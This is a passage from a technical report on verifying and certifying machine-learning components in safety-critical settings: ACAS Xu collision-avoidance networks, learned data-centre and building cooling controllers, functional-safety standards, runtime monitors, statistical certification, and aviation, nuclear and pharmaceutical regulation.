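
Reluplex avoids most of the splits. It starts with trial values that may break some of the network's equations, then repairs the values one by one. Suppose it is searching for an input between 0 and 1 for which the tiny network returns at least 0.5. It sets y to 0.5, which requires the first unit to return 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 and finds the answer, x = 0.5, without a split. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine how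 the rest behave.

Verification time also depends on how many inputs a property covers. In one test, the solver had to show that small changes to an input would not change the advisory. This took six seconds for a narrow range of changes and four hours for a range ten times as wide.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
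| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| The same, with a slower intruder close ahead and moving away | Proved for 42 networks |
| Four rules for particular regions, such as a strong right turn for a near intruder approaching from the left | Each proved for 1 network |
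| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |
| With a large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the advice is weak left or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

Katz, Barrett and colleagues accepted the 35 failures because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real error, in which the network's output differed from the lookup table. The proofs are also slightly uncertain because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Reluplex monitored the rounding errors but could not rule out that one had affected a result.

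### Why correct advice can still end in a collision

All these properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single run of a network. A proof that the network advises a turn does not show that the turn is sharp enough, or that the network will not advise the opposite turn a second later. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". To establish safety, engineers need closed-loop analysis, which follows the controller and the aircraft together over time.

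Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified open-source collision avoidance systems, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents. They divided all possible encounters into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. They then used those advisories to calculate every cell the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this step until no new cells appeared. If none of the reachable cells contained a near collision, the system was safe.

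HorizontalCAS passed with a guaranteed separation of 1,046 feet. Analysing the networks took 227 hours of processor time. The proof assumed that the aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and turned exactly as advised, while the intruder flew straight at 185 feet per second. When the aircraft could deviate slightly from the advised turns, the proof failed until the researchers retrained the networks to give alerts earlier. It also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. A failed proof of this kind does not show that the system is dangerous, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

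In VerticalCAS, near collisions became possible when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. The networks would advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb, and would then reverse their advice. A rule against a second reversal fixed this. Testing advisories one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each could be reasonable for the aircraft's position at that moment.

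### Tracing backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, both aircraft kept a constant speed, the intruder flew in a straight line, and the aircraft receiving advisories followed each one instantly and exactly. These conditions are much easier than those a real system must cope with.

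Their method works backward from collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 small sets according to the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and previous advisory. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if it had followed a given advisory. They then ran the networks to check whether the system would have given that advisory there. If so, they went back another second. If a path reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it was a complete path from a safe start to a collision. If every path ended before reaching that distance, the system was safe.

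Running a network on every possible input is impossible, so Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. A path to a collision found this way might exist only because of the rounding, so they replayed each one with the original networks and used a finer grid if the collision did not occur.

The search usually found a real collision path in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into the intruder's way. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. The switch came as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different numbers as inputs to a network.

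Bak and Tran's one proof of safety shows that, under their assumptions, the rounded version of the system avoids every near collision if the aircraft using it flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second it does not avoid them all, and they found a collision with the original networks at 964. Since 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, the proof is of little use for most unmanned aircraft.

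They also measured how easily ordinary simulation would have found these failures. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 near collisions on average, typically between a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft were changing height relative to each other, the average was 0.07, so more than nine in ten batches of 1.5 million encounters would contain no failures. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no failures supports a claimed failure rate below 2 in a million, which would be correct even though the collision paths still exist.

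These results concern an early prototype, and they don't prove that compression caused the collisions. The original table might also fail in some of the same encounters, especially where a slow aircraft has little chance of getting out of the way. The results do show that dozens of correct proofs about single advisories didn't establish whether the system would prevent collisions.

### Storing the network's mistakes

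One repair, called a safety net, keeps the network despite its mistakes and stores the correct answer for each of them. In a small example, the network's only input is the distance to the intruder in whole kilometres. The network calculates max(0, 5 − distance) − 1.5 and advises a turn if the result is positive.

| Distance (km) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
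| Advice in the table | turn | turn | turn | turn | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| Network's result | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Network's advice | turn | turn | turn | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

The network is wrong only at 4 km, so the safety net contains a single entry, "4 km: turn". The system looks up the distance in the safety net first and runs the network only if there is no entry for it. The system therefore gives the same answer as the table at all eight distances.

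Real distances can fall between the table's whole-number grid points. At 3.8 km, the safety net has no entry and the network alone would output "clear", although the table lists a turn at both 3 and 4 km. The system must therefore first round 3.8 to 4. The guarantee covers only the grid points, so the designers still have to show that rounding is safe between them.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built such systems for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). They trained and checked the networks on every grid point and stored all the errors. Sizes in the table are in mebibytes (MiB), which are slightly larger than megabytes. The last row is a simple calculation for comparison.

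| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but that figure is for a much larger system that also stores a score for every advisory. Their safety nets store only the best advisory, and a plain list of those would be smaller than both the ACAS X table and their totals.

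Each correction in VerticalCAS takes about 280 bytes because it must record the situation as well as the answer. With a 2 per cent error rate, storing the corrections therefore takes more space than listing the answer for every situation. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would reduce the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB, less than the one-byte list. They also warn that the full ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion states for each network to cover, and present their figures only as a demonstration of the method.

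An earlier safety net by Damour and colleagues avoided the rounding problem. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed went into the safety net. The check covers the space between grid points, but they ran it only for fixed speeds and one value of the time input.

### Compressing the table exactly

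A second repair uses no network. In the small example, the eight distances can be numbered from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. The advice in the table is to turn at the first four distances, whose numbers all begin with 0. Checking only the first digit therefore reproduces the table without error.

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compressed the five real ACAS Xu tables, one for each previous advisory, into binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the input, in which branches that lead to the same answers are stored only once. Its size depends heavily on the order of the questions. For one table, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638.

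Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for the table. Much of the reduction comes from leaving out the scores. Boniol and colleagues consider about 94 MB the fair figure for comparison, and the diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller than that. They checked the resulting program against every entry in the tables. On four small computers of the kind an unmanned aircraft might carry, the program took 3 to 7 microseconds on average to give an advisory, while the neural networks took 72 to 514 microseconds.

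They also compared five of the prototype networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the tables give "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where they give a turn. As with record heat in weather forecasts, the important cases are too rare to affect the average much. Part of the disagreement may arise because the networks were trained on an early version of the tables.

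Boniol and colleagues then tested the Reluplex properties on the tables and report that several fail, though the failures are less alarming than they sound. Two of the properties concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so Boniol and colleagues must have tested different versions of these. Two others fail only for previous advisories that Katz, Barrett and colleagues had never tested. The table satisfies the rule that a network broke in the last row of the Reluplex results, which confirms that the network was at fault. Still, Boniol and colleagues raise a fair question about what engineers should do when the table and a sensible rule disagree, because a network that copies the table exactly also copies its mistakes.

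Leaving out the scores also has a drawback when several intruders are near. ACAS X combines the scores for each intruder to find the least bad advisory overall, but the diagrams can handle only one intruder, and the same seems true of the DLR safety nets.

Both repairs guarantee agreement with the table, but somebody still has to show that the table's advice prevents collisions in flight. The repairs make that analysis easier, because a system that rounds its inputs to a grid has a finite number of cases, which Bak and Tran's method requires.

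### Why this is an unusually easy case

The table is a complete specification that gives the right answer for every grid point, so engineers can count and correct every error. They also do not need separate test data. Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the network on the same data, which would be serious leakage in most research but does no harm here, because the network will never receive a grid point that was not in its training data.

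Few tasks are like this. One that is not is recognising a runway in a camera image. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, and nobody has a list of which ones contain a runway. Engineers can collect labelled photographs, but the system will always meet images that are not among them, and a safety net cannot store mistakes that nobody has found. Formal verification could still prove that slight changes in brightness do not change the answer for a given photograph, but not that the system recognises runways in general.

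If engineers have a complete table that they can compress exactly, the case for a neural network is weak. The diagrams are small and fast, and they reproduce the table without error. A network would be more attractive if it could store the scores for several intruders in little space, which the diagrams can't yet do.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators already have a procedure for the table-based systems. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe publish the logic, manufacturers build it into their equipment, and aviation authorities approve both the equipment and its installation in each type of aircraft. For ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system in normal operations for nine months. In service, the equipment broadcasts every advisory to climb or descend, and researchers collect the broadcasts to look for problems.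 Many of the systems described earlier lack such routine reporting.

Machine learning does not fit this procedure well, because nobody can trace a line of code back to a written requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its approach in a concept paper. EASA sorts systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems act much more independently. The paper's second issue, published in 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. A network that advises a pilot would probably belong to Level 1, while an unmanned aircraft that turned by itself would rank higher.

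EASA asks the developer to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions within which the system is meant to work. It also asks for learning assurance, which is evidence that the data, the training and the finished model meet the requirements. Aircraft developers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, in which they break the system's requirements down into requirements for each part, then test the parts and the whole system against them. EASA's W-shaped process adds a second V for the learned component, in which developers prepare the data, plan the training, train the model and verify it. They then convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft and verify it again, since the conversion could change its outputs.

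| What the developer must provide | Collision-avoidance table | Runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Ranges for seven inputs | Weather, light, camera, types of runway and much else |
| Requirement for the model | The table's advice at every grid point | Accuracy on images that represent real flights |
| Evidence for new inputs | Rounding to a checked grid point | Statistical estimates and tests |

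The requirement in the last row is the hardest for a camera-based system to meet. EASA asks for a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data, but acknowledges in its concept paper that the theoretical limits for large networks are usually too loose to be useful. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety net meets this requirement outright because it makes no errors on the grid.

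That is true of the grid, but Christensen and colleagues define the design domain only by input ranges. Other researchers also include the weather and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues treat the two definitions as equivalent for their purposes, which seems too generous because a three-second delay was enough to make VerticalCAS unsafe.

The concept paper is guidance, which EASA is still turning into formal rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. The EU's AI Act leaves the requirements for aircraft largely to aviation law. In June 2026 EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the scope from machine learning to AI in general and splits the requirement on new data into an advance estimate and a later check. A safety net satisfies the later check, but the advance estimate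 remains a problem for large networks.

Industry groups from Europe and the United States are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued initial guidance. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses.

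Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that a system for reading runway signs could fit the existing approval process up to level C of aviation's five assurance levels, where A is for functions whose failure would be catastrophic. They conclude that the standard methods are insufficient for the two strictest levels, A and B.

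## Learned control of cooling plant and other industrial processes

In August 2018 Google announced that a learned controller was running the cooling in several of its data centres. A mistake by this controller would mostly waste electricity or, at worst, overheat some servers. In a chemical plant or a power station, a similar mistake could kill people, so engineers must show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. They cannot show this for a learned component with any test of practical length, so most of the safety has to come from the equipment around it.

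### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the system, for example, that spreading the load across more machines saves energy. But applying the recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work.

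The 2018 version acts directly. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that stay within a set of safety limits. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions and carries them out.

Energy use per unit of cooling was about 12 per cent below its earlier level when direct control began, and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao compared the data centres with their own past using twelve-month averages, which even out the seasons. A new pump or a change in the servers' workload could still account for part of the gain.

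### A fairer test in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a stricter comparison at two sites. The researchers worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One site was a plant that cools several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both, chillers cool water, which absorbs heat from the buildings, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors.

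A conventional controller follows rules written by engineers, which determine how many machines run and their target temperatures and flows, called setpoints. The learned system, BCOOLER, chose the setpoints instead, and the existing equipment was still responsible for reaching them.

BCOOLER and the conventional controller ran on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded data from the first two hours after every handover so that one controller's decisions would not affect the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex. Some of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder, which produced colder water and let the chillers use less power.

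Engineers had tuned the conventional controllers before the trial, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But both trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so the figures are a poor guide to savings in midsummer. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather with high demand, when the machines run close to full capacity and there is little left to optimise.

Four years later, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still relied on these two trials as its evidence for commercial cooling, and described them as experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It did not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, because it required a public primary source on how their controller works. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, though, describe their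 algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. Whether that controller counts as reinforcement learning matters little for safety, since both systems use neural networks to predict the results of possible actions and a search to pick one.

### Problems during the trials

One early model predicted energy use well but was useless for control. The plant's old records came from the conventional controller, which had kept many settings constant. A network could therefore score well on tests by predicting energy use from the weather and the demand for cooling, without using the settings, but control requires predicting what will happen when a setting changes.

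Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For instance, two chillers use more energy than one when demand is low, but less when demand is high. The team cut the number of input sensor readings from 176 to 50, which made the network's predictions depend more on the settings. They also trained it only on data from days when BCOOLER controlled the plant, although the old records contained about ten times as much data.

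The limits BCOOLER had to respect also caused problems. There were 59 on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as water temperatures. Building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others ruled out things that the conventional controller did routinely. BCOOLER kept conditions within the limits most of the time, about as reliably as the conventional controller, which is good enough for limits that protect comfort but not for limits that protect lives.

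The plant also kept changing. Sensors drifted, dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient, and cleaning suddenly restored their efficiency. The team retrained BCOOLER every day to keep up, so a week-old test result came from an earlier version of the model.

### What each safeguard is for

The first safeguard discards doubtful actions. BCOOLER contains ten networks with the same structure but different random starting points. For each possible action, it calculates the average of their predictions, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how much they disagree. For an upper limit, it keeps the action only if

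μ + σ ≤ limit

Suppose the water must not be warmer than 7.2 °C. If the predictions for an action average 6.8 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the sum is 7.0 °C and the action passes. If the standard deviation is 0.6 °C instead, the sum is 7.4 °C and BCOOLER discards the action. This protects against actions that are rare in the training data, where the networks' predictions tend to differ, but not against an error that all the networks share. Ten networks that all ignored the settings could have made very similar predictions, much as the 100 versions of the A-Lab's network could all misidentify the same crystal.

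The second safeguard is to check each action twice. In Google's data centres, the AI system checks the action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. The local check can stop an unsafe instruction even if a software fault in the AI system has disabled the first check. But neither check helps if a limit is missing or a sensor gives a wrong reading.

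In the building trials, the thermometer in one chiller read 1.1 °C higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller 1.1 °C above the limit so that the water in the pipe would be exactly at the limit. This was correct as long as the pipe's thermometer was accurate. If that thermometer had been the faulty one, the water would have been too warm, and every check that used its reading would still have passed.

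The third safeguard is a return to conventional control, which deals with crashes and conflicting limits. The plant reverts automatically if BCOOLER breaches a limit by more than a tolerated amount or cannot find a permitted action. Gamble and Gao also describe a smooth handover to avoid a sudden change that could disturb the plant. The fallback works only if somebody maintains the conventional controller and that controller can handle whatever state the AI leaves the plant in.

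The last safeguard is the operator, who can switch the AI off at any time. In the building trials, if anyone switched BCOOLER off by hand, it could not take over again until Trane flipped a switch. Manual control lets operators handle situations for which nobody wrote a limit. The building managers found such situations easy to recognise but hard to list. Manual control is least useful when trouble develops within seconds, or when the operators have not recently practised running the plant themselves.

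### How process plants keep dangerous failures rare

Where a failure could injure people, plants also rely on functional safety, the engineering discipline that sets limits on how often a safety function may fail and demonstrates that they are met. One example of a safety function is closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose a level based on how dangerous they estimate the plant would be without the function.

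| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance that it fails when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

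Plants usually keep the protective system separate from ordinary control. For example, if a heated tank must never exceed 90 °C, the ordinary controller might adjust the heating to hold it at 60 °C. A protective system with its own thermometer, electronics and shut-off valve stops the heating if the temperature gets too high. The ordinary controller can then fail without causing an accident, so it doesn't have to meet the strictest requirements.

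Engineers distinguish random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic failures, which come from a mistake in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Duplicating parts works well against random failures. If two relays fail independently, each once in 1,000 uses, both will fail on the same use about once in a million. Duplication doesn't help with systematic failures, because two copies of a neural network make the same mistake on the same input. Engineers limit systematic failures in ordinary software by writing detailed requirements and checking the program against each one, but a learned component usually has no such list.

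### What testing alone cannot show

One alternative is to run the component and count its failures. By the 3/n rule, showing that a function fails less than once in 10 million hours, the minimum for SIL 3 in continuous use, takes about 30 million hours without a failure. One unit would take about 3,400 years to run that long. A thousand units would take 3.4 years, but only if they all ran the same version in representative conditions and somebody noticed every failure. For a model retrained every day, like BCOOLER, a day without a failure supports only the claim that it fails less than once in eight hours.

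A function needed only in emergencies has a similar problem, because a plant has too few real emergencies to serve as trials. Engineers can test a simple pressure switch by raising the pressure, which closely resembles a real emergency. A learned component that uses hundreds of sensor readings could receive a different combination in every emergency, and engineers can test only the combinations they think of. A simulator could simulate 30 million hours quickly, but the results would apply to the real plant only to the extent that the simulation matched it.

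The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) say in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. They add that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. Testing can still reveal a bad component, or support a modest claim such as one failure in 1,000 uses.

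### Keeping learned parts out of the protective system

The simplest way round the limit is to use AI only for ordinary control. The main international document on AI in functional safety is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It offers a scheme for classifying AI by its role:

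| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety system, either making decisions or supporting it, for example with diagnostics |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it |

The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk enough for Class III. Deep-learning models usually belong to Class II or III. The scheme allows a system to keep learning during operation only at Level D, so a controller that retrains every day would have to be fully separate from the safety functions.

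Full separation is difficult because a poor controller can make the protective system act more often. Suppose that protection fails once in 1,000 emergencies. If the ordinary controller causes one emergency every ten years, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. A learned controller that causes five emergencies a year would raise that to about once in 200 years, even with the same protective system.

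In an example from the three nuclear regulators, an AI analyses a power station's turbine records and recommends less maintenance, but controls nothing. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra strain on its safety systems. Keeping AI out of the protective system is still the best available option, but engineers should also count how often that system acts before and after they install the AI.

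### Limiting a learned controller with a simple monitor

A runtime monitor can reduce those extra emergencies. This separate component watches the AI during operation and overrides it or hands control to a fallback. In the heated tank, the monitor could return control to the conventional controller at 75 °C, well before the protective system has to act.

The arithmetic for the protective system shows why such limits can be convincing. Suppose that the tank warms by at most 0.5 °C a second, the shut-off valve takes 10 seconds to close, and stored heat then adds another 3 °C. The system must act at or below

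90 − (0.5 × 10) − 3 = 82 °C

Whatever mistake the learned controller makes with the heating, the tank will now stay at or below 90 °C. Engineers need to understand the thermometer, the valve and the physics of the tank, for which they have established methods, but not the network. The limit holds only if the assumptions do. If a new ingredient made the tank warm at 1 °C a second, the same system would let it reach 95 °C.

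Designers also have to decide how tight the limits should be. TR 5469 warns that limits can be so tight that the AI does little more than follow them, which removes the reason for using it. Gamble and Gao restricted Google's controller to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as a result.

This approach works when engineers can write down what is dangerous, as they can for a temperature. They cannot write such a rule for a cracked vial in a photograph, so a monitor for a vial inspector has to look for indirect signs of trouble, such as unfamiliar inputs or low confidence. Both signs are unreliable. An unfamiliar input can be missed when each value is within the familiar range but the combination is new, such as a cold day with high demand for a model trained only on hot days with high demand and cold days with low demand. Low confidence is unreliable because, as TR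 5469 notes, classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Engineers can train a second network as the monitor, but they then need evidence that it works and that it does not share the first network's mistakes.

### Statistical certification over a stated domain

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose measuring a system's failure rate directly. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions to which it applies. The developer then tests whether the system meets this limit, without needing access to the model's internals.

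One test checks an image-recognition network, such as one that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. It starts with a camera image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, the curve gives the probability that a score will be high enough to cause a mistake. A second program averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for chance.

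Levy and Perl aim for a failure probability of one in a billion, the figure used in aviation for critical functions. They point out that a developer can calculate the required number of samples in advance. Even if the estimated failure rate is zero, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

Here α is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. With α = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁹, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer testing a million images a second about 73,000 years. Counting failures instead would require about 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure, which is far fewer but still a very large number of realistic road scenes.

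The method's reliance on a bell curve is another weak point. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, while 10,000 samples seldom reach much beyond four. The test can confirm that the curve fits the sampled scores, but the claim depends on more extreme ones. In earlier work, the method agreed to within 1 per cent with exact calculations on small collision-avoidance networks. In a test on text, it was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is small for most purposes but more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

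Another problem with the braking example is that it starts only with images the network classifies correctly, so it does not count pedestrians the network misses in the original image. It also treats one failure in a billion hours as if it were one in a billion images. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if any single error could cause a failure, the target for each image would have to be roughly 100,000 times stricter.

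Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate covers only the stated conditions, that the bell-curve assumption sometimes fails and that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative. They present the brake as a proof of concept and give no measured results for it. The method seems more useful for modest targets. For a failure rate of one in 1,000, the same formula requires about 2.3 million images, which a developer could realistically test. The first stage is also valuable on its own, because it would make an authority state publicly how much risk it accepts.

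### What authorities ask operators to do

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. If they do use AI, they should:

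- limit its direct control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision
- set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control
- keep staff able to run the plant manually and to check the AI against other sensors
- log the AI's inputs and outputs separately from those of people and other machines
- agree with suppliers on who is responsible for what, and on when the operator can switch AI features off

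CISA adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA acknowledges that current technical standards for AI mostly address office and business computing rather than industrial equipment.

The advice to involve a person conflicts with Google's experience. Its operators found approving every action too much work and asked for the system to act directly. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and someone who had to approve them all would probably soon stop reading them. For fast, routine decisions, it seems better for people to set the limits and review unusual events while a monitor handles the immediate checks. Individual approval makes more sense for rare decisions, such as postponing a generator's maintenance.

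The nuclear regulators' 2024 paper focuses more on the design of the whole system. It recommends pairing AI with the simplest technology that can prevent AI failures from causing harm, and keeping several independent layers of protection. It also says that some uses of AI may be too dangerous to justify, while others may make people safer overall. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material could reduce workers' exposure enough to outweigh a small risk of damage. But the paper states that it is neither a requirement nor guidance.

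The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC says the review, published in October 2024, found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. That conclusion is easier to accept for AI that advises engineers than for AI inside a protective system. A month earlier, the NRC and its partners had written that nobody could quantify the chance of failure for AI used in such a system. The NRC's current project with French and German organisations concerns software that helps regulators analyse written reports of events at nuclear plants.

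Standards bodies are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469, which mainly describes risks and possible methods. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 of the successor as a set of requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional protection around AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The comment period on a draft of the worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

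## Rules for machine learning in pharmaceutical manufacturing

Medicines regulators rely on tests, records and named people responsible for the result, because a simple limit like the one on the heated tank cannot protect against a faulty vial-inspection system. In July 2025 the European Commission published Annex 22, a draft set of such rules for machine learning in medicine factories. It would become part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standard that inspectors apply to these factories.

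Until now, the guide's main rules for software have been in Annex 11. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that this annex was last substantively updated in 2011, without machine learning in mind. Inspectors revising Annex 11 decided to write a separate annex on AI, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The working group, which the agency hosts, wrote the draft with PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates.

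The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February, EMA (2026) expected a final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting put publication in early 2027. In November 2026, Annex 22 was still a draft, and EMA had not published a revised version.

### Which models the draft allows

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers "critical" uses of machine learning, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these uses, a model must be static, so it doesn't learn while in service, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A network that rates a photograph as 93 per cent likely to show a defect is deterministic if it gives that figure every time it receives the photograph. Manufacturers should not use continuously learning models, generative AI or large language models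 for critical work. They may use generative models for other work if qualified people take responsibility for checking the output.

Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting, explained at a conference in December 2025 why language models are a concern. They can give wrong information confidently, and their training rewards answering over expressing uncertainty (talk summarised by McGhee, 2026, in *Innovation and Regulation*). Human review is an imperfect remedy because people become less vigilant when the output is usually right.

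*European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that the main objection in the consultation was to the annex banning particular technologies outright. Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on the intended use, its risks and the available controls. They broadly supported modernising the guide, so the dispute is mostly about the ban. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that drug companies already control variable processes, such as potency tests on living cells, and employ people who may judge the same evidence differently on different days.

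But Drapeau also explains why language models fit the draft's tests poorly. A company that buys such a model usually cannot show that the test cases were absent from the training data. The model's account of its reasoning may not describe how it reached the answer, and a high probability for the next word is weak evidence that a statement is true. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer noticing. These seem to be better reasons for caution than variable output alone.

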